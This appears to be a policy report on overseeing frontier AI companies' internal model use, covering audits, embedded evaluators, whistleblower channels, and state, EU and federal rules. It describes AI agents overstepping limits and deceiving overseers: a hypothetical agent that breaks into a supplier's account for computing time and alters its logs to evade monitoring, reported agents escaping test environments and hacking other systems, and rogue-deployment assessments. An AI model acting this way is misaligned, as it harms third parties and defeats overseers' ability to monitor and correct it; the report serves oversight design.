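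In an outside evaluation, experts from outside the company run their own tests on a model. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets outside teams use their own methods. These teams may find an ability the company missed, but they learn little about what its staff do with the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

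### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms often organise their internal checks as three lines of defence. The first line does the work and manages its everyday risks, the second sets the rules on risk and monitors whether people follow them, and the third, internal audit, examines the other two. In the invented case of the ten-second limit, the training team should have noticed the stalled tests. The safety team would have required a person to sign off changes to reward functions, and would have checked a sample of those changes. An internal auditor might have found that the safety team had checked no samples since March because it was busy testing a new model.

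That finding would embarrass the head of safety and perhaps the chief executive, so auditors need a way to report it without going through either of them. The head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of non-executive board members and meets them without management present. Only the committee should be able to dismiss the head of audit. The committee also needs at least one member who understands how the company trains models, or it will have to ask management what the report means.

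In 2013 a British parliamentary commission found that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. Researchers who train frontier models may be similarly hard to challenge at an AI company. Safety researchers may also combine the first two lines by building safeguards, writing the rules for them and judging whether they work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own. It is still useful, because internal auditors are there all year and outside auditors can start from their files.

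Staff also notice problems that no auditor is looking for. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the advice. A channel for raising concerns has to work even when managers don't want to pass a warning on.

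Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and promised a separate route to the board for complaints about that executive. Earlier that year, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, had asked for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Anonymity offers little protection if only four people knew about an experiment. Staff also need protection from dismissal, and that protection is more dependable when the law requires it. Somebody must also have a duty to reply by a deadline, or complaints may go unread until it is too late, as happened in Google DeepMind's simulated conference.

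### What an outside audit allows one to conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an outside audit. The costs in the table are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can conclude | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks, with access to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem, assuming the company's statements are true | Undisclosed systems, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
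| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas they sampled | Problems elsewhere, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company's important claims are very likely true, and it hid no major training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million a year |
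| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

Suppose a company claims that no agent changed a reward function last quarter without a person's approval. At AAL-1, auditors would read the rule and ask staff whether they followed it. At AAL-2, they would sample changes from the logs and interview the people who approved them. At AAL-3, they could watch the changes as they happened, and at AAL-4, they would also look for chips running unlogged training. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of existing practice and AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

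An accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. The model the auditors examined may be well controlled while researchers use another version with wider permissions and fewer filters. Staff may also change the audited system a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when those conditions change. At a company that alters its training several times a week, auditors would need automatic notice of changes, and everyone would have to agree on which changes matter.

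AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators and their contracts with developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators' pay must not depend on their results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and be free to choose their own methods. A reader can use these conditions to judge whether evaluators were free to reach an honest conclusion. But evaluators who meet all of them could still miss a dangerous model that nobody told them about.

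ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how organisations manage AI. To get a certificate, a company must show an outside certification body that it has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The certificate shows that these processes exist and that people use them, but not that the risk assessments are correct or the models safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and in August 2026 it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

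### METR's report on four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

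METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends assessing whole companies periodically rather than single models at release. As part of the evidence for the four-company report, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a similar three-week test at OpenAI, published in October, found several new weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

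None of the four companies could veto the Frontier Risk Report, but each could redact its own confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

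The most serious weakness was that any company could withdraw without METR telling the public. A company that expected an unfavourable result could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. The report is therefore better evidence about the companies it names than about the industry as a whole.

METR set out its current approach on 14 October. Under the terms it used in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on what was redacted. For its study of Anthropic's pace of research, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The next table compares four arrangements from 2026.

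| Assessment | What evaluators could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Strongest internal models and selected confidential information | Could withdraw silently and redact its own information, but not veto the report |
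| METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact, but METR could disclose this |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and discussions with staff | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment and offered to give evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the offer. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun providing this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), reports that six METR staff have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives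 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require some redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is a doubtful case because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. The income from this group may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but the managers who earn it will care about the relationship with Anthropic.

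OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators receive only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

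Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair. Someone with an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead into another team's files, whereas OpenAI decides in advance which material its evaluators are likely to need. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information an embedded evaluator is there to hear. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Both companies' arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether either will publish a finding that hurts it.

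### Too few evaluators, and too close to the companies

Few people are qualified to do this work. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough, respond to companies' safety claims and carry out all the assessments companies and governments request. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for many audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. The shortage is therefore probably more of experts than of money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work as specialists on an audit, under a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company.

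Evaluators also depend on companies for access. If METR published something that a company considered unfair, the company could decline the next assessment, and METR would lose its best source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. That would put pressure on the company only if investors, insurers or customers cared about the result, or if the law required the audit.

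Money can influence auditors even if their fee doesn't depend on the result, because they may hope for more work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But it is stronger evidence than most of the debate about AI auditing relies on, and it supports having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

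METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It also refuses donations from frontier company employees. A commercial auditor would find independence harder. Financial auditing rules treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor with equally large clients needs at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier companies to audit. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. A fund would make assessors less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry unless someone outside it decided who received the money.

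### Secrets, and evidence that readers cannot see

Each outsider given access to a company's secrets is another person they could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. Evaluators can also work on the company's own premises and machines, which makes theft harder but lets the company watch what they examine.

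Secrecy protects the company, but readers had to take much of METR's redacted study of Anthropic's pace of research on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Accountants check standard claims by settled methods, but there is no such method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If a confidential judgement about this is wrong, other experts may need to see the evidence to discover why.

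Brundage and colleagues reply that many details are legitimately secret and that outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret them. They would give the full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and create a body to inspect the auditors' work. This is a good answer for factual claims, such as whether a monitor was running or a named person approved a change, because a second auditor with the same records should reach the same result. It is less convincing for a claim that the risk of losing control is low. Until methods for assessing that risk improve, a company that wants people to believe such a claim should publish more of the evidence, or at least let a second evaluator judge the same material independently.

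### Private regulators or government evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and could withdraw a licence. Private regulators could pay enough to attract scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can. A company could no longer refuse to be checked, but it might choose a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly take their mortgage securities to whichever rating agency offered the best grade.

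Government evaluators don't need the company's fees, and they may have classified information about threats. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems that developers then fixed before release. But governments pay less than AI companies, and ministers can change an institute's priorities. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation also has the same difficulty with access as METR.

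Governments can also influence how private evaluators work without licensing them. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document for evaluators. Licensing would require more expertise, because officials would have to recognise when a private regulator had missed something. A government that chose the system proposed by Hadfield and Clark would therefore still need its own evaluators. Britain supports both government and private evaluators, since AISI tests models itself and helps fund METR.

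## What law and public disclosure require

Evaluators who work by agreement with a company see only what it has agreed to show them. A law can compel the company to disclose more, but product safety laws usually apply only when a company sells something. A carmaker must meet safety standards before a new car goes on sale, and afterwards drivers, mechanics and journalists find faults that the maker missed. An AI model that a company uses only for its own research isn't sold and has no customers to report its faults.

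Governments supervise some dangerous work long before anything reaches a customer. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before they start testing (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Kwon and Casper's paper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compares the main American and European rules on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026 and finds three ways internal use could escape them.

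The scope of the rules is often unclear. A model that helps to build its successor is both a working tool and part of a research project, so a company can describe its use as deployment, which the rules cover, or as research, which they may exempt. Most rules also call for an assessment at a fixed moment, but staff may retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools, so an assessment from January may be out of date by March. Regulators can demand documents only from a company they know the law covers, but they may need those documents to find out whether it does.

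Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on how a company uses a model, for example whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. That would target the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of that use. A threshold for the total computing power a model uses would be easier to check, though it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

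### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish the required report on each new model only when they release it. Separate provisions cover internal use.

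A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". If the company changes the framework in an important way, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

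Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The law does not specify what the summary must contain and does not require the underlying test results. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company therefore does not have to report that agents now lead half of its research, unless it thinks this creates such a risk.

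The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so the public cannot see them. An earlier version, from August 2025, was more open and included a provision for "Internal use assessment publication," according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

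Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A training researcher who notices an agent tampering with its logs may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

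SB 53 does not require a company to record which model wrote its training code or who approved a change. Its revenue test also captures companies with customers better than companies that use their models only internally. A startup with billions from investors but no revenue would not have to publish a framework or send summaries, however capable its internal model was, though it would still have to report incidents.

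### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new version as closely tracking California's law. The New York State Senate's online code gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The framework and quarterly summaries are much the same as in California, but a company needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule for its summaries. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred.

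Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its main owners and people the office can contact, but it doesn't list the company's models. New York's law also has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

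Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. According to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, registration and 72-hour incident reporting begin on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Quarterly summaries of internal risk have no later start date, so they appear to be due from 2027. The whistleblower protections resemble California's.

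Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

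### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal research

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A year later, The Next Web reported that the European Commission could now examine such models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is still unsettled whether these duties apply to a model that only its maker uses. Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

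The Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and some outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there. Kwon and Casper also argue from recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent with access to code and computing power is arguably such a system.

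The arguments that the EU AI Act does not cover unreleased models rest mainly on two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, and a company could argue that this includes everything an unreleased model does. Kwon and Casper reply that building a commercial product is not scientific research in the Act's sense, and that a model already doing useful work has gone into service. But under Recital 97, the duties for models also do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

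The case for coverage is therefore strongest when a model used in the EU helps to build a product for customers, since the company would struggle to call that work inessential. It is weakest when the model does only safety research. The question may soon matter in practice, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption protects such tests.

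A provider that the Act covers must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested a model, including where the data came from, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which adds two documents for the most capable models: a safety framework describing the company's general approach, and a model report covering a particular model. The report includes the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", according to a passage quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). This comes closer than anything in the state laws to requiring companies to report what part AI plays in research.

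A model report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mostly the framework. If they are right about recital 97, though, many internal models count as placed on the market and need a report too. Companies must update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools. Companies decide for themselves what is material, so a series of small changes may never lead to an update.

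### What pending federal bills would add

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. As Kwon and Casper observe, a company could ignore its requirements for years as long as it kept the model to itself.

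*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes three other bills that mention internal use directly. The July version of one, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal duties much like New York's, including a public framework, confidential summaries of internal risk and 72-hour incident reports. The bill's sponsors have since revised it. Another, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect staff who report security flaws, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

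The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further than any of the state laws in one respect. It would require a company to report when an internal model has shown, without being prompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, even if nothing has gone wrong. The wording is open to dispute because researchers prompt their agents all the time, so a company could claim that the model had only followed instructions.

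Transformer's December survey of the main proposals includes two newer ones. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, but it would do little to regulate the months of internal use before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could observe that use.

### An incident after six months of internal use

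Suppose that in January 2028, when all the state provisions are in force, a large company in San Francisco finishes a model it does not plan to release. Its researchers in California, New York, Chicago and Paris use the model for six months to write training code and run experiments. On 10 July, a security engineer discovers that one agent ran out of computing time and broke into a supplier's account to get more. It used the supplier's machines for nine days and altered its own logs to hide this from the company's monitor. The supplier lost $400,000 worth of computing, and nobody was hurt.

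All three states count the same four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but $400,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

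The agent certainly deceived the company, but whether it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, which the company makes first. A cautious lawyer would report the theft because the laws list evading the developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe, while a less cautious one would argue that stealing some computing time is too far removed from killing 50 people to count. If the agent had left its logs alone, none of the three states would have required the company to report the theft. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an actual incident in which its agents reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

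| Regime | Status in December 2026 | During the six months | After the discovery | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Public framework; summaries of internal risk every three months | Report by 25 July, if the theft qualifies | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration | Report by 13 July, if it qualifies | Department of Financial Services |
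| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit | Report by 13 July, if it qualifies | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but coverage of internal use disputed | Technical documentation, a safety framework and possibly a model report | Report between 12 and 25 July, depending on severity | AI Office |
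| Federal law | Bills only | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

The Code of Practice may be the most likely to require a report. Its incident rules cover a model's whole life, even if the company never releases it, and they include serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone dies. But the rules apply only if the company follows the Code and the Act covers the model. Whether the Act covers it might depend on the researchers in Paris.

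The public might never hear of the theft. Starting in 2027, California must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will include only anonymous, combined figures. Penalties in the United States are small. A company with revenue of $10 billion that failed to make a required report would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation in each state, or 0.01% of its revenue. The maximum fine in the EU would be about $300 million.

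### What fuller disclosure would add

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that companies should answer about the models they use internally. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Releasing such a model would therefore not exempt it.

| Category | Example question | What outsiders would learn | Danger of publishing the answer |
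|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? | How far ahead the company's private tools are | Rivals learn of a new model early |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | How much of the work nobody checks | Details reveal the company's methods |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tested its safeguards? | Whether the safeguards are likely to hold | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade them |
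| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what? | Whether a few people control a powerful system | Critics learn of weak internal rules |

If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start by asking about the differences in capability, the safeguards, the share of changes that experts review, and what the company does when a model behaves worryingly. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changed significantly. In the invented case, the public would have known by early April 2028 that the company had a stronger model than the one it sold, and roughly how much of the model's work people checked. The theft might still have happened, but customers, journalists and legislators could have asked questions three months earlier.

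Companies could give false answers, since outsiders have few ways to check them. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be used against the company later. This argument is reasonable for facts that will eventually come out, such as a model's existence. It is less convincing for the share of changes that experts reviewed, which an outsider would struggle to work out without the company's logs.

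OpenAI argued in September 2026 that the law should require companies, itself included, to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. It has already begun publishing figures on its own research, so the requirement would burden it less than a secretive competitor. The proposal still has merit, because companies with embarrassing figures are the least likely to volunteer them. The harder problem is that companies measure this progress differently. A law would have to specify the same few measures for everyone, or each company could choose those that made it look careful.

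Fist and colleagues want much of the same information, including how companies divide computing between kinds of research and how often people review or step in on each type of task, but they would let companies choose whether to disclose it. They would require companies to publish only how they manage risk and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government. Fist and colleagues prefer policies that would do little harm if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. In the long run, they want the government to set thresholds for the riskiest research and to encourage any company that crosses one to shift computing and staff towards safety work or new applications. Officials would probably struggle to set such thresholds if the companies closest to crossing them could withhold their figures.

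The framework's 23 recommendations also include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would place its own staff inside frontier companies. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 468* that the recommendations would give governments more options as powerful systems develop. Toner and colleagues expect better figures to give a clearer picture of automation, but warn that ruling out an intelligence explosion in advance may remain difficult.

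### Public or confidential reports

Confidential reports can contain more than public ones. A company can tell a regulator exactly how its monitors work without telling the people who want to evade them, and it may investigate its own faults more willingly if it does not have to publish what it finds. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues recommend a general public report and a more detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators.

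Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would help rivals little. This is persuasive for broad measures, such as how much a model improves with more training compute. It is less persuasive for how a company divides its computing power, because a sudden shift towards one kind of training would show competitors what to investigate.

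Publishing such figures could also make companies race. If one reveals that it has moved half of its computing to automated research, others may feel they have to follow. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping some computing figures confidential for this reason, though they consider the overall danger minimal. Nobody has measured the effect, and secrecy may not prevent it, since companies can also race when they overestimate a rival's progress.

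Confidential reports have a different weakness, in that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has read them. California's summaries go to an office that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. If the office lacks the experts to question a summary, or receives only the company's conclusions, the summary may change nothing. More people can notice a problem in a public document, as critics did when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Kwon and Casper list possible remedies, including giving regulators the underlying test data and building up the government's capacity to assess AI systems, but do not recommend a particular one. They point to precedents in the banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical industries.

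Companies could publish results and keep methods confidential. They could disclose when a model first worked on its successor, what share of training changes a person reviewed, and how close they are to their own thresholds. The public would learn a good deal from this, with very little benefit to rivals. Companies could tell the regulator exactly how they divide their computing and how their monitors work, and some of this information could become public after a year or so. The regulator could publish a short quarterly statement listing which companies had reported, which reports its staff had checked against the original records, and which questions a company had declined to answer.
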